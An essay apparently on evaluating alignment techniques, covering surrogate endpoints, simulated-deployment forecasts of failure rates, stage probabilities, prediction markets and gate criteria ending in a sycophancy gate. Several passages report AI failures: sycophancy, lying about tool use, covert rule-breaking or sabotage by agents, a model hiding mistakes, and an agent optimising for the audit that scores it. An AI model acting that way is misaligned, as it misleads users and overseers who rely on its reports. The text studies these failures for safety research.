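Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the true effects follow a normal distribution. The threshold for shipping then takes four steps.

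1. Find how much real improvement each point on the evaluation predicts. This is *C* / (*V*ₛ + *N*ₛ). Since *C* is the square root of 0.216, or about 0.465, the answer is 0.465 / 5 = 0.093 points.
2. Find how uncertain that prediction is. The remaining variance is *V*ᵧ − *C*² / (*V*ₛ + *N*ₛ) = 0.09 − 0.0432 = 0.0468, which gives a standard deviation of 0.216 points.
3. Find how large the predicted real effect has to be. A normal variable has a 5 per cent chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the prediction must be at least 1.645 × 0.216 = 0.356 points above zero.
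4. Find the evaluation gain *x* that predicts this much. Solving 0.05 + 0.093(*x* − 0.5) = 0.356 gives *x* = 0.5 + 0.306 / 0.093, or about 3.8 points.

The average change gains only half a point on the evaluation, so few changes reach the threshold of 3.8 points. The company would ship about 7 per cent of its changes and reject 2.5 per cent without an A/B test, but it would still have to test the other 90 per cent. Even an *R*² of 0.6, which would please most researchers, saves only about one test in ten at this level of risk. If *R*² were 0.3, the threshold would rise to 6.3 points and the company would ship one change in 200 without a test.

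The calculation assumes that the company knows the numbers in the table exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from past changes. When Schultzberg simulated companies with 100 past changes each, a fifth of them ended up with a rule that exceeded the 5 per cent limit. With 400 past changes each, 6 per cent of the companies did.

The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one. Schultzberg constructs two kinds of change, and within each the evaluation does not predict the real outcome at all (*R*² is zero). One kind tends to raise both the evaluation and the real outcome, and the other tends to lower both, so pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81. A company that relied on this figure could use the evaluation only to tell the two kinds apart, which it could already do.

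### Results with real users

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested competing headlines on its readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected *R*² was 0.023. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no change could ship without a test.

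This result probably arose because clarity and clicks are different things, and a headline that withholds the point may well get more clicks. Noise can't explain it, because both measurements were fairly precise. The example is therefore weak evidence about evaluations designed to predict clicks, but it does show that the rule falls back on testing when the surrogate is poor.

Meta has reported a more successful surrogate. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how changes to an AI assistant would affect user engagement in A/B tests. They started with a program that uses a conversation to estimate whether the user will come back within six hours. They combined its score with other information available before launch, fitted the combination to past experiments and froze it.

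The frozen combination predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The A/B tests confirmed 58 of these predictions, contradicted none, and were inconclusive on the rest. The raw score made 72 such predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong sign.

All 31 errors came from comparing models of different capability tiers. Most of the correction came from a term recording whether the new model was in a higher or lower tier than the old one. Between models of the same tier, the combination was right 25 times out of 42 and the raw score 23 times out of 40, so the improvement came mostly from separating changes of tier from changes within a tier. This resembles the pooling problem Schultzberg describes, and it suggests that a surrogate for alignment might also need separate checks for small adjustments and for new generations of models.

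Engagement is also a doubtful goal for alignment. Users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B test, so a perfect surrogate for engagement might have supported releasing it.

### When expert agreement is not enough

Alignment researchers often validate an AI judge by showing that it agrees with human experts. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested whether such agreement extends to the outcome the experts' ratings are supposed to serve. They had 16 language models rate aspects of the teaching in American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons, using transcripts. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons.

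The researchers also had a measure of how much more or less each teacher's pupils learned over the year than their earlier results and circumstances predicted. For each pair of lessons, they checked whether a model ranked the two in the same order as the experts did, and whether its ranking matched the order of the pupils' gains.

Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match learning gains any better. In many cases they matched them less well, and gave higher ratings to the lessons of teachers whose pupils had learned less. Combining models did not help either. When Hardy and Kim counted only the cases where three models gave the same rating, the match with learning gains often got worse, which suggests that the models misjudge teaching in similar ways. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error.

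The measure of learning is noisy and describes a teacher's whole year, while each transcript covers part of one lesson, so weak correlations are unsurprising. The study also covers only one subject and age group. It compares ratings of existing lessons, so it doesn't test whether a change that raises the ratings would raise learning. Still, it gives a reason not to treat agreement with experts as the final check. An AI judge that matches expert auditors on transcripts may predict harm in use just as poorly.

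### Which paired data exist for alignment

None of this work is about alignment techniques, so extending trial-level surrogacy to them is an inference. Each technique would count as one trial. Researchers would compare a model with the technique to an otherwise identical model without it, measuring the technique's effect on a benchmark or audit score and on how often the model misbehaves after release. They would need both measurements for many techniques of the same kind, and no developer appears to have published such a collection.

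The closest example is an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had a newer model write a replacement. They counted failures in the new answers and, after the newer model's release, counted the same kinds of failure in real use. The study covered 20 kinds of ordinary failure, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool.

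For failures whose rate changed by at least half between models, this simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. For common failures, the simulation was clearly the better stand-in, which OpenAI could tell by checking both against real use.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. That figure overstates how well the method predicts, because some failures are always far more common than others and even a crude forecast would reflect this. For GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change was about as accurate overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model makes a pointless web search as if using a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

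Replaying old conversations also can't show how people will change their questions to suit a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that, for this reason, an offline comparison alone cannot predict an A/B test. In OpenAI's data, these changes mattered less than expected, and most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved.

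These pairs compare whole releases, each of which bundles many changes, so they test whether a stand-in can track the behaviour of new models but not whether it can track the effect of one technique. The same measurements would work for a single technique if a developer ran an A/B test with and without it. Sycophancy is a good candidate because it is common, graders can recognise it in a transcript, and OpenAI now tests for it before release. A developer that recorded the test result and the change in real use for every relevant update would gradually build the collection of pairs it needs, though reaching even 100 updates could take years.

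Outside researchers can do part of this with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the predictions were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for failures related to agentic work, which is rare in WildChat.

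Sheahan and Carroll also found agreement at the cross-system level: 11 models ranked in almost the same order on WildChat and on Petri, the automated audit. The close match is surprising because Petri's scenarios are meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats. They suggest that everyday conversations may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures. If ordinary failures drive the score, a technique could improve it without making a catastrophe less likely.

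### Why catastrophic failures have no pairs

No catastrophic failures have occurred so far, so every technique's measured effect on them is zero. The denominator of *R*² contains *V*ᵧ, the variance of the effects on the real outcome. Because the measured effects don't vary, *R*² is undefined, however many techniques researchers test and however precise their audits are.

Collecting more data would not make very rare failures practical to measure directly. With a sample of 100,000 conversations, researchers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure at least once if it occurs in about three of every 100,000 conversations. For a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations, they would need a sample of about three billion. Even then they might see only one failure. Comparing techniques requires many failures with and without each technique, and every one would be a disaster that the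 techniques are meant to prevent.

Researchers could instead measure a less severe outcome, such as covert rule-breaking by AI agents inside a company. This is worth doing because such incidents occur, and a technique that fails to reduce them is unlikely to prevent anything worse. But these incidents would also be a surrogate, and nobody has data on how well a technique's effect on them predicts its effect on catastrophes. Assuming that the relationship found for sycophancy also holds for sabotage would repeat the mistake of pooling different kinds of change.

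A good explanation of why the surrogate should work would help, and researchers may have little else to rely on for catastrophic failures. CAST is a reason to be cautious about such explanations, since suppressing extra heartbeats also had a sensible rationale. The investigators found the error because they could count deaths in both groups.

### Random checks after adoption

A surrogate that has passed every check can still become a worse predictor of the real outcome once developers choose changes based on their surrogate scores. New models may also respond to the evaluation differently from the models researchers used to validate it.

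Adopting the surrogate makes this harder to notice. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company ships changes with high evaluation scores without A/B testing them, so it no longer measures their real effects. It tests only changes with middling scores, where the old relationship may still hold.

Schultzberg simulated a company that accepted a 10 per cent risk that a shipped change would not help users. Partway through the simulation, high scores stopped predicting better results. The true risk was then 31 per cent, or about six harmful changes in every 19 shipped. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulated runs.

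The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the high-scoring changes. When the simulated company tested a random 40 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the break in 96 per cent of runs. The sample has to be random because staff might choose changes they already doubted or were sure would pass, and neither group represents what the company ships.

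For alignment techniques that target ordinary failures, a developer could randomly select some of those it adopted on audit scores alone and run the full comparison with users on them. The share it checks would have to depend on how many techniques it adopts. A developer that adopts five a year would get only about two results from checking 40 per cent of them, so it would do better to check all five.

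## Why stage probabilities are undefined without an endpoint

A developer that checks its adopted techniques against real use builds a record of which ones passed. Alignment researchers can't yet turn such records into probabilities of passing each stage, and a shortage of data is only part of the reason. Drug companies use such probabilities to plan. If a laboratory knew that one in four techniques that pass small-model validation also pass a frontier-scale test, it could work out how many to start with and how much computing power to reserve.

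### The argument

1. A stage probability is the chance that a technique which has passed one gate will pass the next.
2. A probability needs an event, so the technique must either pass or not pass.
3. At a gate that tests efficacy, passing means reaching a stated result on some endpoint.
4. Alignment researchers have not agreed on an endpoint.

Therefore, "the probability that this technique passes" does not refer to any one number.

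The definition makes the probability depend on the gate already passed as well as the one ahead. Suppose that 20 of 100 techniques work, that the early gate lets through 18 of them, and that the later gate passes every technique that works and no others. If the early gate also lets through half of the 80 that don't work, 58 techniques reach the later gate and 18 pass it, or 31 per cent. If it lets through only a tenth of the 80, 26 reach the later gate and the same 18 pass, or 69 per cent. The stage probability more than doubles, although only the early gate has changed.

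A gate is binary by design, because its threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no event, as a pass mark does with an exam score. Some researchers would object to treating success this way. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* reproduces the debate that followed. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that "alignment is not binary", and Ajeya Cotra argued that there is no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. They are probably right about alignment, but a gate can still have a yes-or-no result.

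The team also has to decide whether a technique that passes after rework counts as a pass. If each attempt is independent and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance of passing within three attempts is 66 per cent.

Only gates that test whether a technique works need an efficacy endpoint. Anthropic, which has run several of the largest trials, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The chance that a technique will stay within a fixed computing budget, or keep refusals of harmless requests below 2 per cent on a named test, is well defined without an efficacy endpoint.

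A team can choose an endpoint before the rest of the field agrees on one. Once the team has written its endpoint down, its stage probability is defined, even if nobody knows the value. But the team can't use a pass rate from another team that chose a different endpoint, and nobody can quote a rate for alignment techniques in general.

### Undefined, unmeasured and barely measured

The claim that inoculation prompting has a 60 per cent chance of working at frontier scale is undefined. No experiment could count for or against it until someone specifies which behaviour should change, by how much, and compared with what.

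Other probabilities are defined but unmeasured. One is the chance that a method that ranks first on a small-model leaderboard will halve the rate of deception in a particular audit of a frontier model after the full production pipeline has run. A developer could measure this, but none has published enough trials to estimate it.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, suggest training a model to forecast whether an intervention will work before anyone runs it, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. Such a forecaster could be very useful for estimating stage probabilities, but it would have to learn from past results, so someone would first have to decide which results count as successes.

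Their own study gives limited data on one well-defined probability, the chance that the top method on a leaderboard beats the untreated model on a held-out benchmark. The top method passed for all ten failures, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 69 to 100 per cent if the failures are treated as independent trials. This figure applies to small models and one system of agents, and any improvement counted as a pass.

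More experiments would help with the deception audit and the leaderboard methods, but they can't help with the claim about inoculation prompting until somebody defines success.

### One set of trials, three pass rates

The trials already run at or near frontier scale show how much the choice of criterion matters. Here are three criteria that a reasonable person might use:

- **Near gain:** a statistically significant improvement on tests close to what the technique was trained on.
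- **Held-out gain:** an improvement on realistic tasks that nobody used to train or choose the technique.
- **Release:** a developer has used the technique in a model it released.

| Case | Near gain | Held-out gain | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's midtraining documents | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's midtraining on Gemini 3 Flash | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
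| Honeypot training on Sonnet 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethical-advice training on Sonnet 4 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Rewards for beneficial traits | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Sonnet 5's training data for an early Opus 4.8 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Passes among the clear cases | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

The pass rate is 75, 50 or 100 per cent, depending on which column is used. Much of the difference comes from honeypot training, which nearly eliminated misbehaviour on similar tests but did not improve results on the held-out audits, and was still used in a released model.

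Several of the unclear entries could be argued either way. The weak-to-strong trial gives a clear answer only for near gain, because it used production preference data and no wider set of realistic tasks, although The Decoder's report that the results "vanished in production" suggests a plain failure. The shift that OpenAI's documents produced in the model's answers may or may not count as significant. Google DeepMind's tests were deliberately unlike its training data and may have helped the team choose its recipe. The tests of the ethical-advice data were all far from the training data, which is the opposite of the weak-to-strong trial's problem.

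For the early Opus 4.8, the agent was optimising for the audit that produced its score. Chen and colleagues also describe their evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment". The release column is nearly empty because developers seldom announce which techniques they left out.

The pass rate ranges from 43 to 86 per cent for near gain, 29 to 71 for held-out gain and 14 to 100 for release, depending on whether all unclear cases count as failures or as passes. These ranges describe only seven cases, two of them from the same study, and three companies ran all seven. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unsuccessful trials went unpublished.

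### What three passes in four can support

Suppose researchers settled on near gain and its four clear cases were a fair sample. With three passes in four, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the pass rate is about 19 to 99 per cent. At the lower limit, three or more passes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, as would three or fewer at the upper limit. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the data. To estimate a rate of around 75 per cent to within 10 points either way, researchers would need about 70 trials.

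This uncertainty grows when a technique has several gates to pass. The overall chance is the product of the stage probabilities, so with three gates that each have the same probability,

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.016

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

Both 25 and 75 per cent are well inside the interval from the four cases, but the overall chance is 1.6 per cent at 25 per cent and 42 per cent at 75 per cent. To get one technique through, a laboratory would need to start about 64 candidates on average at the lower figure and two or three at the higher, which would require very different research programmes.

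Multiplying the stage probabilities is also valid only if each is conditional on passing the previous gate as defined. Multiplying the rate at which techniques beat a benchmark by the rate at which developers adopt techniques that impressed their staff does not give a meaningful probability, because the second rate is conditional on a different gate.

### Forecasting without an endpoint

If a probability is just a degree of belief, a forecaster can feel 30 per cent confident without defining an endpoint. A research manager with a rough sense that one idea is more promising than another should act on it. But without an endpoint, nobody can score the forecast afterwards, and two people who both answer "30 per cent" may have different events in mind.

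People who run forecasting sites constantly face this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes resolution criteria as the small print that settles whether an event counts as having happened. In one market, Iran's supreme leader would have counted as out of power if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

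The Superalignment project attracted several such questions on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. In *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, the endpoint was a single critic's judgment. A trader asked whether the "core technical challenges" were those Yudkowsky saw or those OpenAI saw. The question's author chose Yudkowsky's view, and the trader pointed out that if the team was working on a different problem, the answer might already be no. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the author resolved the question as NO based on a retweet by Yudkowsky.

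A related market question let the Superalignment team decide whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz's account suggests that the market probability of success was around 15 per cent in July 2023. He bet against it, partly because he was confident that the team would not fool itself into declaring success. The bet was sensible, but it depended partly on the team's honesty as a judge, since either a better technique or a more gullible team would have raised that probability.

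Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had a more technical rule. It listed qualifying examples, such as detecting deceptive alignment in a language model and identifying when it develops, and allowed others on an "I know it when I see it" basis. The question also had to resolve as NO if the team dissolved first. This apparently happened, so the result reflects a company reorganisation and is little evidence about the research.

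Other questions depend on what OpenAI announces. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* gave a 1 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of June 2027. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* runs until the start of 2030 and stood at 21 per cent. It resolves as YES if OpenAI's leaders are at least 95 per cent confident that their current techniques would produce a safe superintelligence and no senior colleague disputes it. The question could therefore resolve as YES for a poor technique if the company is overconfident, or as NO for a good one if it is cautious.

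The companion question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, was at 23 per cent. Taken at face value, the two prices imply at least a 56 per cent chance that OpenAI makes neither statement in the required form. Although a technique must either suffice or not, OpenAI could make neither statement because it stays silent or its leaders disagree. Both markets are thinly traded, so the exact prices are weak evidence.

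The control problem is how to keep advanced AI under control, whether by alignment or by other means such as restricting what it can do. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* reports an April 2022 forecast of a 10 per cent chance that somebody would solve it before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across many tasks. A solution that came after AGI but before superintelligence would still count as NO.

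The forecast therefore depends on both when the control problem is solved and when AGI arrives. It should fall when people expect AGI sooner, even if they have learned nothing new about control. The median forecast for the first AGI moved from 2043 to 2037 while the essay was being written. By October 2024, Metaculus showed a 1 per cent chance of a solution before "weak" AGI, but part of that pessimism may have reflected how soon forecasters expected AGI.

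### Letting adoption or a panel decide

Using adoption as the endpoint would make a stage probability definite without requiring agreement about alignment, because a developer either uses the technique in a released model by a given date or doesn't. A start-up selling training data may need this probability. But developers often adopt techniques for reasons other than efficacy, and they could raise the pass rate to 100 per cent by adopting every technique.

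A panel is a better substitute because its members can weigh evidence that no single test captures. They can also give a yes-or-no verdict by a fixed rule, such as five votes out of seven. The resulting stage probability is well defined, but it is the chance that the panel approves the technique, not the chance that the technique works.

Suppose 40 per cent of the techniques that reach a panel work. The panel approves 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. The stage probability is then

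0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

and two-thirds of the approved techniques work. If the panel becomes more lenient and approves 60 per cent of the techniques that don't work, the stage probability rises to 72 per cent, but only half of those approved work. A laboratory that tried to maximise its pass rate would prefer the worse panel.

Choosing the panel brings back some of the disagreement about endpoints. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) collects forecasts of the share of experts who will call the techniques of the time sufficient. The median forecast was about 30 per cent in March 2025, and Metaculus showed 19.8 per cent in June 2026. The latter figure is a predicted share of votes, not a 20 per cent chance that the techniques suffice. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how many votes make a pass, and experts who call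 a technique sufficient might have different risks in mind.

A broader group of judges may be easier to convince. A Manifold market put the chance that most AI researchers will believe alignment is solved at 34 per cent, conditional on no AI takeoff before 2030. This figure could differ from the 1 per cent for an OpenAI announcement even if forecasters agree about the techniques, because the two questions have different judges, deadlines and conditions.

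Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase* probably has the most carefully specified panel. A year after AGI arrives, the author will ask three leading AI systems whether at least 90 per cent of leading developers have agreed on a clear plan for developing AI safely. To count as clear, the plan must be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing. At least two-thirds of well-informed people must also agree that its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The author will check the AIs' answers against discussions among human experts and against forecasts of catastrophe in prediction markets.

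This would be much easier to apply than "alignment is solved", but "well-informed" needs a definition, and confirming one forecast with others could be circular. The AIs would also be judging a consensus about the safety of systems like themselves. The market's 35 per cent forecast was about whether experts would agree, and they could agree and still be wrong.

### Averaging over endpoints

If no endpoint is agreed, why not use several and average? With weights *w* that add up to 1, the combined probability is

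P(pass) = *w*₁P₁ + *w*₂P₂ + … + *w*ₙPₙ

where each P is the chance of passing under one endpoint.

This weighted average is the right calculation for a team that knows its managers will choose one of three endpoints but not which. Each weight is the chance that the managers choose that endpoint. The team can use the average to plan its budget now, then replace the average with the probability for the chosen endpoint once the managers decide.

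When people disagree about what counts as success, the weights instead express how much each endpoint matters to them, and no amount of data will show which weights are correct. If we take the pass rates from the table at face value, equal weights give 75 per cent. Someone who puts 20 per cent of the weight on near gain, 70 on held-out gain and 10 on release gets 60 per cent. The average also hides differences that matter for safety. Honeypot training passes two of the three criteria but fails the one a user would probably care about most.

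Averaging over possible endpoints can also give the wrong probability of passing several gates. Suppose a company will use one of two equally likely endpoints at all three gates, and that a technique has a 25 per cent chance of passing each gate under one and a 75 per cent chance under the other. The average chance at the first gate is 50 per cent, and using that figure for all three gates gives a 12.5 per cent chance of passing them all. But the company will use the same endpoint throughout, so the chance of passing all three is 1.6 per cent under one endpoint and 42 per cent under the other, which averages to about 22 per cent.

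### Counting person-years instead

One alternative to gates is to estimate how much of the work is finished. In early 2026, a researcher estimated that alignment was about 10 to 20 per cent done.

The estimate builds on a scale of possible difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is the question in computer science of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The researcher had AI chatbots estimate the person-years behind each, and compared the estimates with the effort spent on AI safety so far.

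| Field | Estimated person-years | Finishing point |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | Engines and vehicles were reasonably safe, around 1900 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | About 3.5 million | Crews had landed on the Moon |
| AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | None specified |

The researcher then looked at what the older fields had achieved with similar effort. Steam engine safety was close to solved in the 1880s, after about 10,000 person-years. Rocketry passed 27,000 person-years in about 1954, when an American test missile had flown 200 miles and crashed, and a Moon landing still seemed decades away. The researcher thought alignment looked harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo.

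The method is useful because it requires no stage probabilities and credits work that never passes a gate, such as ruling out a bad approach. But the count is rough. Starting from much the same staffing data, one chatbot estimated 5,300 to 8,700 person-years of safety work and another estimated 12,000 to 26,000. A reader also objected that a person-year achieves more now than in the nineteenth century, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. The researcher replied that the figure of about 10 per cent rested mostly on progress in the last five years, when researchers already had those benefits. The percentage is therefore mainly a judgement about progress, with person-years providing a scale.

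Calculating the remaining work from that judgement requires a total. If 10,000 person-years are 10 to 20 per cent of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using the full range for effort so far widens this to between 18,000 and 270,000.

The total depends on what "done" means, just as a stage probability depends on what "pass" means. Somebody who wants released models to stop flattering users and following hidden instructions might reasonably think that much more than 20 per cent of the work is finished. The figure might be near zero for somebody who wants a superintelligence that people can safely leave unsupervised and thinks this needs an idea nobody has had yet, even if the two agreed on every person-year spent so far. Historians can choose the endpoint for steam engines and Moon rockets in hindsight, but alignment researchers would have to choose theirs before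 they know what finished work looks like.

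## How gate criteria could be written

A team writing a gate only has to define success for one technique, one failure and one decision. Product managers, machine-learning engineers and drug regulators have written gates for years, and an alignment team can borrow from all three.

### Must-meet and should-meet criteria

Many companies manage new products with a method called Stage-Gate, which separates must-meet criteria from should-meet criteria. A must-meet criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the product is legal, and a single "no" stops the project. Gatekeepers score the remaining projects on should-meet criteria, such as the size of the market, and add up the points, so a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another.

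According to Stage-Gate, the company behind the method, gatekeepers choose between go, kill, hold and recycle at each gate. "Recycle" means sending the project back for more work. "Hold" would suit an alignment technique whose test was uninformative, since the technique has neither passed nor failed. Robert Cooper, who devised the method, recommends tougher gates that remove weak projects before companies spend more on them.

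Any criterion that bears on safety should be a must-meet criterion. Suppose a team scores a technique out of ten for its effect on flattery, its cost and its freedom from side effects, and requires an average of 6. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 average 6.3, so the technique passes, even if the 1 means the model has started hiding its mistakes. Scores are more useful for ranking techniques that have met every must-meet criterion when there isn't enough computing power to test them all.

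### Readiness levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) adapts NASA's scale to machine learning. Its ten levels run from 0, where researchers work out an idea on paper, to 9, where the system is in use and staff monitor it.

More people review the work as it advances. At level 0 the head of the research team checks the mathematics alone. At level 1 other members of the team judge the rigour of the first experiments. Engineers join at level 3 to review software practices and documentation. By level 4 the developers must show that the system is useful on real data. At level 8 a panel representing everyone with a stake in the product reviews each requirement and the evidence for it.

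Work can also return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". In a particle physics project, the team went back from level 4 to level 2 to develop a better inference method while the rest of the system moved ahead. After release, any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. Alignment teams could adopt this rule almost unchanged for techniques in released models.

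The card that follows each technology through the levels is also useful. The example card, for a system that helps pathologists inspect brain tissue, lists an accuracy above 0.97 on five types of cancer, with the caveat that this result assumes images from exactly the same sensor as in training. A card for an alignment technique could record its limits in the same way.

However, the levels mostly rate the maturity of code, data and deployment. Lavin and colleagues ask for ethics checks throughout, but the team building the system writes its own requirements, and reviewers check whether the system meets them. If the main requirement for a chatbot were that users like its answers, a flattering model with tidy code and good monitoring could reach level 9.

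In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose adding five gate-like criteria to readiness assessments of military AI, the first of which is alignment. They suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints, and they acknowledge that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement. Their rule also needs to specify the number of tests, because finding no violations in 50 tests is much weaker evidence than finding none in 50,000.

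### "Adequate and well-controlled"

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) sets out seven characteristics of such a study. These are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the disease improving on its own. The right-hand column below extends them to alignment.

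| Drug study | Test of an alignment technique |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives and a planned analysis | A written claim and analysis plan before training |
| Valid comparison with a control | An otherwise identical model without the technique |
| Patients who have the disease | A model that shows the failure |
| Comparable groups, usually by random assignment | The same starting model, with random seeds assigned by chance |
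| Measures against bias, such as blinding | Graders who don't know which model wrote an answer |
| Well-defined and reliable measurement | A fixed endpoint and grading procedure |
| Adequate analysis of the results | Error bars that reflect variation between training runs |

The drug must also be standardised, which for an alignment technique means having a written recipe. Studies without a proper control can support a claim but can't be its only basis.

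### One trial or two

For decades the FDA usually expected two pivotal trials before approving a drug, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the agency's most senior officials, made one trial the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept the statistical case for two trials. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly favour it about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000. But they argue that modern biology provides other reasons for confidence, such as evidence that the drug reaches its target, and that a second trial takes years and costs perhaps $30 million to $150 million.

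The FDA followed this in June with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The comment period closed in September. That month, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

Alignment researchers should not yet copy the FDA's new default of requiring one trial. Prasad and Makary say that the FDA may still require a second trial when a treatment has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action" or affects only a surrogate outcome. Most alignment techniques fit both descriptions. The FDA also warns that one trial at the usual significance level may let through too many false positives when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work.

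The two tests should differ in design. The FDA points out that two trials are less likely to share a hidden flaw if they are different than if they are identical. For a technique that reduces flattery, one test could use scripted questions and the other long conversations. The agency also considers every relevant trial, including unfavourable ones, so an alignment team should report every training run it made.

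### Staged evaluation of health AI

Developers of medical AI have come closest to combining these traditions. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommends that developers define the intended clinical outcomes before they build a system, preferably in public, so that they can't switch to more convenient outcomes later. The system must then work on data from a different group of patients before anyone tries it in a clinic.

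In November 2026, a team mostly from Google proposed a newer version for generative AI in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). They divide the work into developing the base model, developing the product and monitoring it after release, and combine fixed-answer benchmarks, AI graders and expert review in every phase. They reject universal cutoffs and want clinicians and developers to set numerical pass marks together at each product gate, according to the clinical risk. This is sensible, since a missed allergy in a hospital summary matters more than a clumsy sentence about diet. But they don't give any pass marks, so anyone using the framework to write a gate would still have to set them.

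### An illustrative gate document for sycophancy

The example document below uses a hypothetical technique and invented numbers. The technique fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant politely keeps a correct answer after the user objects without a good reason. The failure it targets is giving in to such objections.

The endpoint is the cave-in rate, the share of test conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer to a question after the user mistakenly objects. The test supplies the correct answer and presents it as the model's own, so that the treated and untreated models receive the same objection.

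A model that never changed its answer would have a cave-in rate of zero, so the document also limits how far the model's acceptance of valid corrections may fall. This is tested with conversations that start with a wrong answer, to which the user correctly objects.

| | Gate 1: toy demonstration to small-model validation | Gate 2: small-model validation to frontier-scale test | Gate 3: frontier-scale test to production use |
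|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The recipe reduces caving in a small model that researchers trained to flatter | It also works in ordinary small models from two families | It works in a frontier model after all later training |
| Endpoint | Cave-in rate in 1,000 scripted conversations | Cave-in rate in 2,000 scripted conversations | Cave-in rate in 5,000 replayed user conversations with a mistaken objection |
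| Comparator | Same model, with equal training on unrelated conversations | As at gate 1, for each model | Same pipeline, with unrelated conversations in place of the recipe's |
| Minimum effect | Average rate falls by half, and every treated run beats every untreated run | Whole 95% confidence interval for the fall is above 5 points in both models | Average rate falls by a third, and every treated run beats every untreated run |
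| Held-out test | Subjects absent from the training data | Two benchmarks the team has never seen | A long audit that outsiders write after the recipe is final |
| Permitted capability loss | 5 points on general ability | 3 points on general ability and on accepting valid corrections | 2 points on each, and no meaningful rise in refusals of harmless requests |
| Replication | 3 runs with the recipe, 3 without | 5 with and 5 without, for each model | 3 with and 3 without |
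| Evaluation awareness | Record any remarks about being tested | Effect persists when prompts look like ordinary chats | At least half the effect on the audit remains when researchers suppress the model's recognition of tests |
| Judge | A colleague outside the team | Researchers from another team | An outside panel that approved the criteria in advance |
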